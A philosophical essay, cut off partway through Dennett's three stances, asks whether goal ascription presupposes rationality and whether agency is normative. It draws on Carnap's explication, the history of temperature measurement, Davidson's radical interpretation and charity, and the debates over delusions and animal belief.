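# Whether ascribing goals presupposes norms of rationality, and whether that makes agency a normative concept

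## The question, and how temperature was made precise

People ascribe goals to one another, to animals and sometimes to machines. When a cat sits facing a closed door, for example, someone might say that it wants to go out. Philosophers of mind call this a goal ascription, and they disagree about what entitles anyone to make one. The speaker can see the cat sitting at the door but can't see its desire to go out. Rainwater also collects behind a closed door and runs through when somebody opens it, but nobody seriously thinks the water wants to get in.

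If the cat wants to go out, it presumably believes that the door is the way out and expects that someone may open it. If its beliefs were different, the same behavior could suggest a different desire. A cat that has heard the dog come home, for example, may be waiting to greet it. The speaker settles on a combination of belief and desire that would make it sensible for the cat to sit there. Philosophers disagree about whether the speaker has to proceed in this way or only finds it convenient.

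### Attitudes, norms and coherence

Wanting and believing are propositional attitudes, mental states whose content can be stated in a that-clause. The cat wants that the door be open; it believes that someone will come. In *Mental Events* (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson picked out the mental by the verbs for such states, such as "believe", "intend", "hope" and "notice", and by an oddity in their grammar. Replacing one name for a thing with another usually leaves a true sentence true, but after an attitude verb it can make the sentence false. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. On this view, a goal is a state of affairs that a system desires or aims at under some description, and an agent is something that has goals and acts on them in light of what it believes.

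A concept is descriptive if applying it correctly implies only something about how things are, as in "The bathwater is at 40 °C". A concept is normative if applying it correctly implies something about what ought to be, or about what there is reason to do or think. If a lie is correctly called wrong, for example, there was reason not to tell it. A norm-relative description, such as "illegal in France", states how something stands to a standard without endorsing the standard. A visitor who thinks the French law absurd can still apply the phrase correctly, and a lawyer can check it against the statutes without any opinion on how people should behave. Saying that a cat's behaviour conforms to some canon of rationality may likewise involve no endorsement of that canon.

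Rationality also needs to be divided into coherence, which is the consistency of a person's attitudes with each other, and being right about what is worth wanting. Davidson included both when he wrote that an interpreter will favour an account on which a person comes out "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as the interpreter judges such things. Imagine a man who devotes his life to collecting bus tickets whose serial numbers are divisible by seven. He holds no contradictory beliefs about his tickets, prefers more of them to fewer and trades shrewdly. He is coherent, though few people would call his aim a good one. A woman who wants health, company and useful work has good aims, but she is incoherent if she prefers health to company, company to work, and work to health. So an argument that agents must be coherent does not by itself show that they must want good things.

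### The argument in three steps

Davidson and his compatriot Daniel Dennett both held that nobody can credit a creature with beliefs, desires and goals without a rationality assumption, the assumption that its beliefs, desires and behaviour largely fit together as they should. The "should" invites a further thought about what kind of concept agency is. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Ascribing goals to something requires assuming that it is largely rational.
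2. That assumption applies a norm, so agency is a normative concept.
3. Normative concepts resist precise definition, so agency will resist it too.

A critic can reject any one of these claims without rejecting the others. Observers might be able to identify goals from behaviour, or from the mechanism that produces it, without assuming rationality. If they do need that assumption, it might be a descriptive law about how agents operate, or a description relative to a norm, so that calling something an agent doesn't imply a judgement about how it ought to think. Or agency might be thoroughly normative, and someone may still define it exactly.

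The main support for the claim about definition is that philosophers have tried for a very long time to define knowledge and rationality, and no definition has won general assent. Temperature is the natural example on the other side, because people once had only a vague idea of warmth and scientists made it exact. Davidson himself likened ascribing attitudes to measuring lengths and temperatures. If agency is more like temperature than like knowledge, the pessimism about definition is premature. Judging whether it is requires knowing how scientists made temperature exact.

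### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, that can serve the same purposes. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two phases. The explicator first clarifies which use of the old word is at issue. This must be done with examples and informal remarks, because an inexact concept cannot be stated exactly. For example, the logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Methodology*). The explicator then gives explicit rules, ideally a definition, for using the new concept within some theory.

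Carnap judged the result by four criteria:

- Similarity. People must be able to use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter. Considerable differences are allowed. A whale was a clear case of the everyday concept *fish*, and the biologists' replacement excludes it.
- Exactness. The rules for the new concept must be more exact than those for the old.
- Fruitfulness. The new concept should figure in many general statements, which means empirical laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one.
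- Simplicity. This ranks last, and decides between candidates that do about equally well on the rest.

All four are matters of degree. There is accordingly no single correct explicatum, only better and worse ones for a given purpose.

Warmth was one of Carnap's examples of explication. Everyday speech has a classifying word, "warm", and a comparative, "warmer than"; science added a quantity, as in "25 degrees centigrade". De Benedetto (2020), in *Explicating 'Explication' via Conceptual Spaces*, illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. A woman dips her arms into ten buckets of water, two at a time, and reports which is warmer. She can rank most of them, but two pairs feel the same to her. A thermometer then gives 15 °C and 16 °C for the buckets in one pair, and 34 °C and 35 °C for those in the other. These readings satisfy similarity because they preserve every ranking she made by feel,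 and they add exactness because they break the ties. With felt warmth, a first bucket may also be indistinguishable from a second, and the second from a third, although the first and third feel different. This can't happen with temperature, because two buckets that each have the same temperature as a third have the same temperature as each other.

P. F. Strawson objected that to explicate a concept is not to solve the philosophical problem about it but "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language and should disappear with it. Strawson's objection is weak in the case of warmth, since a parent who asks whether the bath is too hot for the baby is satisfied with a thermometer reading. It could be stronger in the case of agency, because someone who wants to know whether a creature really has goals may well feel that a number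 on a new scale answers a different question.

### From felt warmth to an absolute scale

The standard account of how temperature became measurable is *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Aristotle classed hotness among the qualities, which admit of degrees but not of equality, and contrasted them with quantities such as lines and surfaces. Instruments alone did not make temperature precise. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*).

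A shared temperature scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, and experimenters had to learn how to produce them. Granados Mateo (2026) recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry in 1776, when even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Part of the variation came from air pressure, but the manner of boiling also seemed to matter. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the airless water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually found that the steam above boiling water, at standard pressure, was a steadier reference than the water itself.

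Fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. Suppose that instrument makers fill thermometers with different liquids, mark 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divide each tube evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Deciding which is right is an example of what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. An experimenter wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. To infer X from Y, he needs the law connecting them, X = f(Y), but to establish that law he would already have to know the values of X. People who study the mind face the same circularity. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* attributes some of psychology's slow progress to a failure to acknowledge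 it.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should reach a temperature exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on the 80-degree scale he used. In the mixture, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could check it without a thermometer that everybody already trusted.

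The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault, in results published in 1847, used a less demanding test. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, instruments of that type must at least agree with each other, so he built several of each type, varied the details and compared the readings. According to the NYU notes, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C when an air thermometer read 350 °C, whereas air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other up to roughly 340 °C. The test assumes hardly anything about heat. It relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Passing it would not prove a type correct, because two types could each have passed and still have differed from each other.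 Regnault showed that air was the most consistent candidate, which was enough for practical purposes, but he never established that air expands evenly with temperature.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, complained in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) that a scale tied to one gas was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", however well it served in practice. He found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had argued that an engine produces work by letting heat down from a hot body to a cold one, much as a mill produces work by letting water down over a wheel. He had also argued that the work a perfect engine produces from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine contains steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed to define the degree so that a unit of heat descending through one degree would produce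 the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

James Joule then persuaded him that an engine does not merely pass heat along but converts some of it into work. In 1854 Thomson put forward a second definition, on which the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If a perfect engine takes in 400 units of heat at the hot end, gives out 300 at the cold end and turns the other 100 into work, the ratio of the hot end's absolute temperature to the cold end's is four to three.

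No one can build a perfect engine, so physicists still had to connect the definition to actual instruments. Thomson and Joule argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read absolute temperature exactly. They then forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled, which showed how far each gas departed from the ideal. For air the corrections were small, about 0.03 of a degree at 20 degrees above the melting point of ice and about 0.4 at 300, according to the NYU notes. But they had taken these measurements with the thermometers they meant to correct. Later physicists treated the correction as a process to repeat, in which one estimates the error with the existing thermometer, recalibrates it, estimates again, and checks whether the corrections shrink. Chang calls this epistemic iteration.

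### What made it possible

Several conditions had to hold for all this to work:

- Felt warmth already supplied a rough order. People mostly agree about which of two buckets is warmer, so instrument makers had something to match before they had numbers.
- Experimenters could produce reference states, such as saturated steam at standard pressure, that came out the same every time.
- They could test instruments against each other, and so did not have to wait for a correct theory of heat to find out which were reliable.
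- Thermodynamics tied temperature to heat and work. That freed the scale from any one substance and gave temperature a place in many laws, which is Carnap's fruitfulness.
- Each generation used the standards it inherited and let the results correct them. Even sensation, the original standard, came under correction by instruments that people had first trusted for agreeing with it, as the NYU notes point out. A metal door handle feels colder than the wood around it, and a thermometer gives the same reading for both.

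Norms played a part in this history. Regnault could always have varied one more detail, so somebody had to judge when the agreement was good enough. Granados Mateo stresses that such judgement was unavoidable, though trained and far from arbitrary. But these were norms for physicists, who never had to ask what temperature water ought to have. If agency is normative in the way the three-step argument holds, it differs from temperature in this respect, because an observer could not say what the cat wants without some view about what it would make sense for the cat to do. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* draws a similar distinction, holding that researchers can standardize the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. A concept that differs from temperature in either of these ways might still meet most of the conditions in the list. It would probably have most trouble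 with the first, because people who disagree about what makes sense may not supply an agreed order to begin from.

### Three things "made precise" may mean

The claim that normative concepts resist precise definition conflates three achievements: an exact definition, a reliable measuring procedure, and a reduction, which means defining one vocabulary in terms of another or linking the two by strict laws. For temperature, the three came separately. Physicists achieved the reduction when they accounted for temperature in terms of the energy of particles.

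All three appear in BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), the official guide to the unit from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The definition fixes the Boltzmann constant k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One kelvin is then the change in temperature T that changes the thermal energy kT by that many joules. The definition doesn't prescribe an experiment, so the guide separately lists methods for measuring temperature, such as measuring the speed of sound in a gas. Because these methods are slow and complicated, it also provides for agreed practical scales. The values assigned to the fixed points on those scales stay in force even if later research finds them slightly off. The definition comes from statistical mechanics, in which temperature measures the average thermal energy for each independent way a system can store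 energy.

In 1847 Regnault had an excellent procedure for measuring temperature, but no definition of temperature that was independent of the gas he used. Thomson gave such a definition a year later, though he could apply it only approximately because Regnault had not yet published the vapour densities he needed. Thomson's definition was exact, but he had not reduced temperature to anything more basic, and he was mistaken about what heat is. He wrote in the same paper that the conversion of heat into mechanical effect was "probably impossible".

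In logic, truth can be defined exactly even though it provably cannot be reduced to the form of sentences. Tarski showed how to define truth exactly for a formal language, working from within a richer one. He also proved that a consistent language of any real strength cannot contain a predicate that applies to all and only its own true sentences. No description of a sentence's form, however complicated, picks out exactly the true ones. Davidson offered this as an analogy for the mind, but warned against straining it. He thought that mental characteristics depend on physical ones, so that no two events could be alike in every physical respect and differ in some mental respect. But he denied that any strict laws connect the vocabulary of belief and desire with the vocabulary of physics. He was denying reduction, which leaves open whether someone could define agency exactly in terms of belief,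 desire and reasons, or devise a dependable test for it. He based his denial on the rationality assumption itself. Someone interpreting another person has to keep revising the whole account of what that person believes and wants so that it continues to make sense, whereas a physicist explaining one physical change by another does not.

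## Davidson's case that only a largely rational creature has beliefs and desires

Davidson arrived at the rationality assumption by thinking about how one person could come to understand a complete stranger. An anthropologist might land among people whose language no outsider speaks, knowing nothing about what they believe or want. She would have to work out their meanings, beliefs and desires from their behaviour, a task Davidson called radical interpretation. Few real interpreters start with so little. He chose the case because it excludes whatever an interpreter happens to know about somebody's culture and leaves only what must be true of a person if anyone is to understand him.

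Davidson took up a problem from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who had asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language by watching its speakers. Quine advised translators that an assertion that seems startlingly false probably reflects a hidden difference of language. Davidson turned this advice into the claim that a creature nobody could interpret as largely rational would have no beliefs or desires.

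### What the interpreter can observe

The anthropologist can observe what people do and the circumstances in which they do it, but not what their words mean or what they believe, and her evidence can't assume either. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, proposed that she begin with one very general attitude, holding a sentence true. She can often tell from a man's behaviour that he accepts a sentence, even though she doesn't know what it means or which belief leads him to accept it.

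Suppose an anthropologist sees a man accept the sentence "Tolu ven" on wet mornings and reject it on dry ones. His acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes about the weather, and she knows neither. The sentence could mean that it is raining, in which case he believes on wet mornings that it is raining, or it could mean that the sun is out, in which case he believes on wet mornings that the sun is out. Davidson called holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief. If the anthropologist knew either one, she could work out the other, but without either she can make any meaning fit by choosing a belief to match.

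In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Kirk Ludwig traces the difficulty to an inference that speakers make. A speaker who believes that it is raining, and knows that his sentence means that it is raining, concludes that the sentence is true. The interpreter sees only this conclusion and has to work out both what the speaker believes and what the sentence means.

### How charity breaks the circle

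Davidson's solution was to fix one of the unknowns by assumption. The interpreter assumes that people are mostly right about their surroundings. If the man accepts "Tolu ven" when it rains, he probably believes that it is raining, and so the sentence probably means that it is raining. This is an application of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should find the other person largely consistent and correct. With its help the anthropologist can proceed in stages:

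1. She records which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances.
2. She puts to one side the sentences that people accept whatever is happening, as English speakers accept "2 + 2 = 4". She starts with sentences like "That's a rabbit", which people accept on some occasions and reject on others.
3. She pairs each of these with the condition that holds, in her own opinion, when people accept it. This gives her statements such as: "Tolu ven" is true if and only if it is raining.
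4. She looks for words that recur, and works out what each contributes to the sentences that contain it.
5. She tests the resulting rules on new sentences and revises them where they fail.

For example, people might accept "Kesh ven" when snow is falling and "Tolu dar" when rainwater is lying on the ground. An interpreter guesses that "tolu" means rain, "kesh" snow, "ven" falling and "dar" lying on the ground. She can then predict that people will accept "Kesh dar" when snow is lying on the ground, although she has never heard the sentence. Davidson took the form of her statements from Tarski. A Tarski-style theory of truth must yield, for every sentence s of a language, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p". Tarski could assume that p translated s. Davidson hoped to confirm the statements by observation first, and then derive the translations from them.

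Charity leaves room for mistakes. If the man accepts "Tolu ven" on a dry day while a neighbour is hosing the roof above him, the interpreter should treat him as mistaken. He has heard water on the roof, and anyone might have made the same mistake. She could instead decide that "Tolu ven" means that either it is raining or somebody is hosing the roof. That would make him right, but it would also make his language peculiar. So she weighs agreement against simplicity and against what she knows about how people go wrong. But "charity is forced on us," Davidson wrote. She can't wait to check that these people deserve it, because she has no way to identify anyone's errors until she has matched some of their sentences with some of hers.

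Davidson later divided the principle of charity into two. Under the Principle of Coherence, an interpreter tries to find a person's attitudes and actions consistent and reasonable. Under the Principle of Correspondence, she tries to find his beliefs about his surroundings mostly true. Ludwig notes that philosophers have traditionally treated being rational and having mostly true beliefs as separate, because a person could reason perfectly while Descartes's evil demon deceived him about everything around him.

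### The hippopotamus in the refrigerator

People also interpret their own neighbours this way. Someone watching a ketch sail past says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are two-masted yachts that differ in the position of the smaller mast. He may have misjudged the mast's position. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, and his belief about the boat is true.

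Davidson's *On Saying That* (1968) gives a more extravagant example. A man says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator." If his words have their usual meanings, he has a very strange belief. He then says that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and doesn't mind being touched. He adds that the juice tastes good, that it costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast.

A listener who still thinks he means hippopotamuses must now credit him with the false beliefs that they fit into refrigerators, cost a dime each and have pleasant juice, and with a plan to have one for breakfast. If he uses "hippopotamus" to mean orange, everything he has said is true, and it makes sense that he goes to the refrigerator in the morning. The listener only has to accept that he uses one word in an unusual way.

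No single remark proves that the man means oranges. After his first sentence, he might have been the victim of a practical joke. Each further remark makes the usual translation harder to maintain, and Davidson thought that beyond a certain point nothing decides, even in principle, whether a speaker has odd beliefs or an odd vocabulary. He also thought that disagreement requires a great deal of agreement. Two people can disagree about whether there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator only if they have roughly the same animal in mind. If the man also disputes the size, shape, colour and most other features of hippopotamuses, he is no longer contradicting anybody about them.

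### Why one belief needs many others

So far, charity might be just a good working rule for translators. Davidson thought it reflected what beliefs and desires are, and part of his case concerns how a belief comes to be about one thing rather than another.

Ludwig points out that nobody would take someone to believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer without also taking her to believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and have space inside them, that desks are solid, and so on. If she denies all this, then whatever she thinks is in the drawer, she doesn't think it is a gun. The content of her belief depends on its place among her other attitudes, a view that philosophers call holism.

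In *Mental Events*, Davidson used holism to explain why behaviourists had failed to define mental states in terms of behaviour. A behaviourist might define believing that there is life on Mars as a readiness to answer "Yes" to the question "Is there life on Mars?" But this definition works only for people who understand English, notice the question, and intentionally say "Yes" in reply. Every attempt to repair the definition brings in another mental term, because a belief affects what people do only in combination with their other beliefs and desires.

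The relations that give a belief its place are largely rational. The belief that there is a gun in the drawer is a reason to believe the drawer isn't empty. For someone who wants to hide the gun from the police, it is also a reason to lock the drawer. If a woman's supposed beliefs never supported or ruled out one another, and never combined with her desires to produce a suitable action, nothing would make one of them a belief about a gun and another a belief about the gas bill.

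Ludwig accepts Davidson's conclusion, but he admits that examples of this sort establish only a minimal coherence. A person could have enough connected beliefs to think about guns and still contradict herself often, or reason ineptly most of the time. To support the stronger claim that an agent must be largely rational, he suggests increasing the incoherence step by step. As the beliefs fit together less well and the actions make less sense in light of them, people become less sure that they are looking at an agent. He doesn't expect a sharp cutoff, since "agent" is a vague word. This is good evidence that people's willingness to call something an agent depends on how rational it seems to them, but poor evidence about how rational it must be. Some philosophers have settled for weaker versions of charity.

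### Too many interpretations

Davidson also argues from what would happen if most of a person's beliefs could be false. Suppose the anthropologist gives up charity and allows that people may be wrong about the weather most of the time. Then "Tolu ven" may mean that the sun is out, and the man mistakes every wet morning for a fine one. Or it may mean that the village is on fire, and he believes this whenever it rains. Each translation requires a different set of false beliefs, and each fits his past behaviour perfectly.

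Further observation won't help the interpreter. If the speaker puts on a broad hat before he goes out, she can suppose that he wants to keep off the sun, or that he thinks hats protect people from smoke. Without charity, she could always adjust his beliefs and desires to save any translation, so she would never have a reason to prefer one. So if anyone is ever justified in interpreting a stranger, charity must be a sound assumption.

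Ludwig compares charity with the assumption that nature is uniform. Scientists infer future regularities from past ones, which is reasonable only if nature continues to follow general laws. It doesn't follow that nature will, and David Hume argued that nobody can establish this from experience without assuming it. Similarly, the anthropologist's need for charity doesn't guarantee that the people she is interpreting are mostly right. To reach that conclusion, Davidson had to show that a speaker must be open to interpretation.

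### What Davidson calls normative

An interpreter applies standards of consistency and truth when she decides what someone believes. This alone doesn't show that belief is a normative concept, because scientists apply such standards to everything they study, as Regnault did when he compared his thermometers. Davidson concedes this in "Problems in the Explanation of Action" (1987), an essay in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He claims more narrowly that when an observer explains an action, she identifies both the action and the attitudes that explain it "as directly answering to our own norms". A chemist has to be reasonable to find out that a flask contains acid, but she doesn't identify the acid by holding it to norms of reason.

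One of Davidson's examples is a man who puts his foot down to crush a snail. The man must want to crush a snail and believe that he will crush one by putting his foot down. The contents of the belief and the desire then imply that there is something desirable about putting his foot down, and Davidson called this implication a primitive aspect of rationality. If the man believes that stamping only frightens snails away unharmed, his desire to crush one doesn't explain why he stamped, and an observer has to look for a different desire.

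Davidson argued that explanations of action identify attitudes by their contents. The contents determine how the attitudes relate to one another and to the world, and these relations must meet at least rough standards of consistency and correctness. If they fall too far short of these standards, nothing counts as a belief, a desire or an intention. He added that the standards are "norms, our norms, there being no others".

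This makes rationality a constitutive condition, one a state must meet to be a belief or a desire at all. Davidson was not urging people to be more rational or asking interpreters to approve of those they interpret. Calling the condition a norm is a further step. A figure must have three sides to be a triangle, but that requirement is not a norm for triangles. Davidson took the step because he thought an interpreter can rely only on her own sense of what follows from what and what it would be reasonable to do. He opposed philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, who, as he saw it, hoped to reduce rationality to formal or other non-normative features.

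To illustrate what such a reduction would miss, he described a tribe of monkeys that give a certain cry when danger threatens and respond as if to danger when they hear it. An observer can explain all this without mentioning beliefs. If a monkey gives the cry when no danger is near, it has responded to something that usually accompanies danger, and it has made no mistake unless it believed there was danger. Davidson was arguing that nothing in a stimulus-response explanation has to count as an error, whereas beliefs can be wrong. He wasn't denying that monkeys have beliefs.

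### No strict laws between mind and body

Davidson relies on these norms of rationality to deny that strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. A strict law, in his sense, needs no proviso that other things are equal. Few generalizations outside physics are strict. For example, pressing certain buttons on a calculator makes it display certain numerals, but not if the power fails. Geologists and biologists also rely on provisos, so needing them doesn't yet set the mind apart.

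In *Mental Events*, Davidson distinguished two kinds of rough generalization. Some can be made exact by adding detail in the same vocabulary. For example, it is only roughly true that a metal rod expands when heated, but physicists can improve on this by specifying the metal, the pressure and the temperature range, all in the language of physics. Other generalizations can be made exact only in a different vocabulary, and Davidson included those that link the mental with the physical in this second kind.

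Imagine that neuroscientists find a brain state that has so far occurred only in people who believe that it is raining. They then find it in a woman who is watering her garden in a sun hat and remarks that there isn't a cloud in the sky. If the correlation were a strict law, they would have to conclude that she believes it is raining, whatever else she said or did. An interpreter may treat the scan as useful evidence, but she can't rely on it alone. She has to fit the woman's beliefs to everything the woman says and does, because that fit is what makes a state a belief about rain.

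Neuroscientists could respond by looking for a more complicated brain state that matched the whole pattern. Davidson allowed that some very long physical description might apply to all and only the people with a given belief. But he denied that anyone could have reason to trust that correlation as a law, since an interpreter may always have to revise her account of the person. He admitted that nothing he could say on this subject deserved to be called a proof. The argument depends on the claim about norms, because if the standards of rationality were just more facts about how brains work, neuroscientists might hope to discover them and build them into the law.

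Davidson still thought that mental events are physical events. He held that mental events cause physical ones, as when a decision makes an arm move, and that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. Since no such law contains mental terms, it must apply to the decision under a physical description, so the decision must be a physical event. He called this position anomalous monism.

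### Delusions and self-deception

Many people have beliefs that fail any standard of rationality. The philosophers John Campbell and Lisa Bortolotti have considered what delusions imply for a view like Davidson's. A man with the Capgras delusion, for instance, insists that an impostor has replaced his wife. He may concede that the woman looks and talks exactly like his wife, but no evidence changes his mind. His belief is irrational, but he certainly seems to have it, and his doctors seem to understand him when he reports it. Such patients therefore seem to be counterexamples to the claim that only rational creatures have beliefs.

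Davidson can answer that his condition applies to a person's attitudes as a whole and permits many local failures. Ludwig quotes his description of irrationality as a "perturbation of reason". To describe the delusion, the doctors must suppose that the man believes he has a wife, remembers what she looks like, and knows what an impostor is. Otherwise "That woman isn't my wife" wouldn't express a delusion about his wife.

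Self-deception is harder to accommodate, because it violates the person's own standards. A man might put a letter from his bank in a drawer and avoid the drawer, while assuring everyone, including himself, that he is solvent. He seems to believe both that he is in debt and that he isn't. But an interpreter who attributes to him the single belief that he both is and isn't in debt is no longer making sense of him.

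Marcia Cavell, in her introduction to Davidson's collection, summarizes how he explains contradictory beliefs. A person can accept each of two contradictory propositions without accepting their conjunction if he keeps them apart. Davidson accordingly pictured the mind as containing several partly independent structures of belief, desire and memory. He also held that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. For example, a man's dread of ruin may cause him to believe that he is solvent, although it is no evidence that he is.

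This accounts for irrationality against an orderly background, but Bortolotti doubts that the background is always orderly. Delusions often fit badly with the rest of what a patient thinks and does. The man may go on living with the supposed impostor and never report his wife missing. Everyday prejudices and superstitions can fit badly too, yet people still call them beliefs.

Davidson could reply that in the worst cases it is no longer clear what the patient believes. This is plausible for a husband who shows no concern about where his wife has gone, and Campbell likewise asked whether such patients still mean by their words what other people mean. But the reply is a little too convenient, because if every incoherence is either too slight to matter or too severe to leave a definite belief, no patient could count against the view. Davidson might not mind, since he was making a claim about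 what belief is, not a prediction about patients. He would still have to explain how much incoherence is compatible with having a belief, which his phrase "to an adequate degree" leaves open.

### From the interpreter's needs to the nature of minds

An assumption that interpreters cannot do without might still be false. A detective can solve a burglary only if the burglar left some trace, but it doesn't follow that every burglar leaves one. Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this kind of doubt in their article "Is Radical Interpretation Possible?", and the linguist Noam Chomsky made related criticisms. They observed that nobody learns a language from the radical interpreter's starting point. Field linguists know a great deal about people and other languages, and Chomsky argued that children owe much of their syntax to their genes. If real learners never have to rely on so little evidence, it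 is hard to see why a mind should have to be intelligible from that evidence alone.

Davidson replied that he wanted to know what makes thought and speech intelligible to others, and that he had never offered radical interpretation as a method for linguists or a theory of how children learn to talk. He wrote that his question would remain even if everyone spoke English or Polish from birth, which nobody does. Whatever grammar children start with, they have to learn what words mean from people who already use them, and they depend on what they can perceive those people doing. From this Davidson inferred, in a passage Ludwig quotes, that "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language".

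Ludwig grants that language must be a possible means of communication, but he argues that communication would be possible even if only creatures with similar beliefs and similar languages could understand one another. To show that a speaker's beliefs must be mostly true, Davidson needed the much stronger claim that any possible speaker could correctly interpret anyone with a language, in any circumstances, from public evidence alone. Human beings can communicate without that guarantee because they know that other people have the same kind of body and live in similar surroundings, and can guess from this what a stranger is likely to be thinking.

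The gap is more serious for the Principle of Correspondence than for the Principle of Coherence. A man who believes that every wet morning is fine could still be coherent, so the threat of too many interpretations mainly supports Correspondence, the claim that people are mostly right about the world. The case for Coherence rests on how beliefs get their content, and it would hold even if there were no interpreters. There is little reason to count a state as the belief that it is raining if it neither supports nor excludes any other belief and never helps to produce an action.

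Davidson also had a bolder answer. On Cavell's account, he thought that people have no concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like beyond what the best interpretation would assign. If so, the comparison with the burglar fails, because there is no hidden fact for the interpreter to miss. Fodor disagreed and wanted to tie the contents of attitudes to states inside the head, which would have those contents whether or not anyone could work them out. If Fodor was right, charity describes a limitation of interpreters, and minds may be stranger than any interpreter could discover.

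### Animals without language

Davidson denied that the cat at the closed door wants to go out. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued that a creature has propositional attitudes if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers (Ludwig 2011, *Triangulation Triangulated*). Most philosophers think that thought does not depend on language, and many of them would see a reason to give up the rationality assumption if it entailed Davidson's conclusion about animals.

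Davidson reached the conclusion partly through holism. A dog called Rover chases a cat and barks up an oak. Nothing Rover could do seems to show whether it believes that a cat went up the tree or that a furry quadruped with pointed ears went up the oak. Each belief would also require a network of other beliefs about cats, animals or trees, and Davidson thought that only a creature with language behaves in ways complicated enough to justify attributing such a network.

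Ludwig replies that Rover's behaviour rules out many beliefs we might ascribe to him. Rover peers into the branches, runs round the trunk and settles down to wait, so he evidently doesn't believe that the cat has vanished or turned into an acorn. An observer can describe his belief with many equally good sentences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings describe the same temperature. Ludwig also recalls a story about a hunting dog that belonged to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. The dog came to a place where the quarry could have taken any of three roads, checked two of them for the scent, and set off down the third without checking. If a dog really did this, it would look very much like reasoning by elimination.

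In his main argument, Davidson claimed that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and so must understand that a belief can be false. He cited surprise as evidence, because someone who is surprised recognizes that things are not as he thought. He then argued that only creatures that communicate with each other have any use for the concept of error, since they need it to make sense of what others say.

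Ludwig finds weak points throughout Davidson's argument. Child psychologists report that young children who already talk go through a stage in which they cannot recognize that one of their earlier beliefs was false, yet these children surely have beliefs. An omniscient being would never be surprised, and it would be odd to conclude that it had no thoughts. People also use the concept of error outside conversation, for example when they correct their own earlier opinions. *Davidson on Believers* goes further, arguing that on the most plausible consistent readings of Davidson's arguments, experiments can falsify at least one premise. Davidson conceded in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) that his considerations did not amount to a proof.

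The claim about rationality loses little if we drop the claim about language. An observer who thinks Rover is after the cat has found a belief and a desire that make sense of his barking and waiting. If Rover ignored the cat when it climbed down and went on barking at the empty tree, she would have to revise her account. Because Rover can't talk, she has less behaviour to check her account against, and she has to describe his beliefs more coarsely than she would a person's. But she tests her account much as the anthropologist does, by seeing whether the creature's behaviour continues to make sense.

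## Dennett's case that rationality is assumed in order to predict

Davidson's anthropologist wants to know what people mean, whereas Dennett began with the more practical problem of predicting what something will do next. His first example was a chess-playing computer, and he concluded that its opponent does best to assume that it is rational. He also concluded, much more boldly, that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by assuming it is rational has beliefs and desires, and that having them consists in nothing more than being predictable in this way.

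### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three stances that a player might take towards the computer in order to predict its next move:

- From the physical stance, she works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the electricity through every circuit until the machine printed its move, but the calculation would defeat anybody. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.
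- From the design stance, she works from what the parts are for. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions and find its reply without knowing anything about the wiring. Her prediction will hold as long as nothing malfunctions.
- From the intentional stance, she asks which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has. She assumes that the program works and also that it is a good one.

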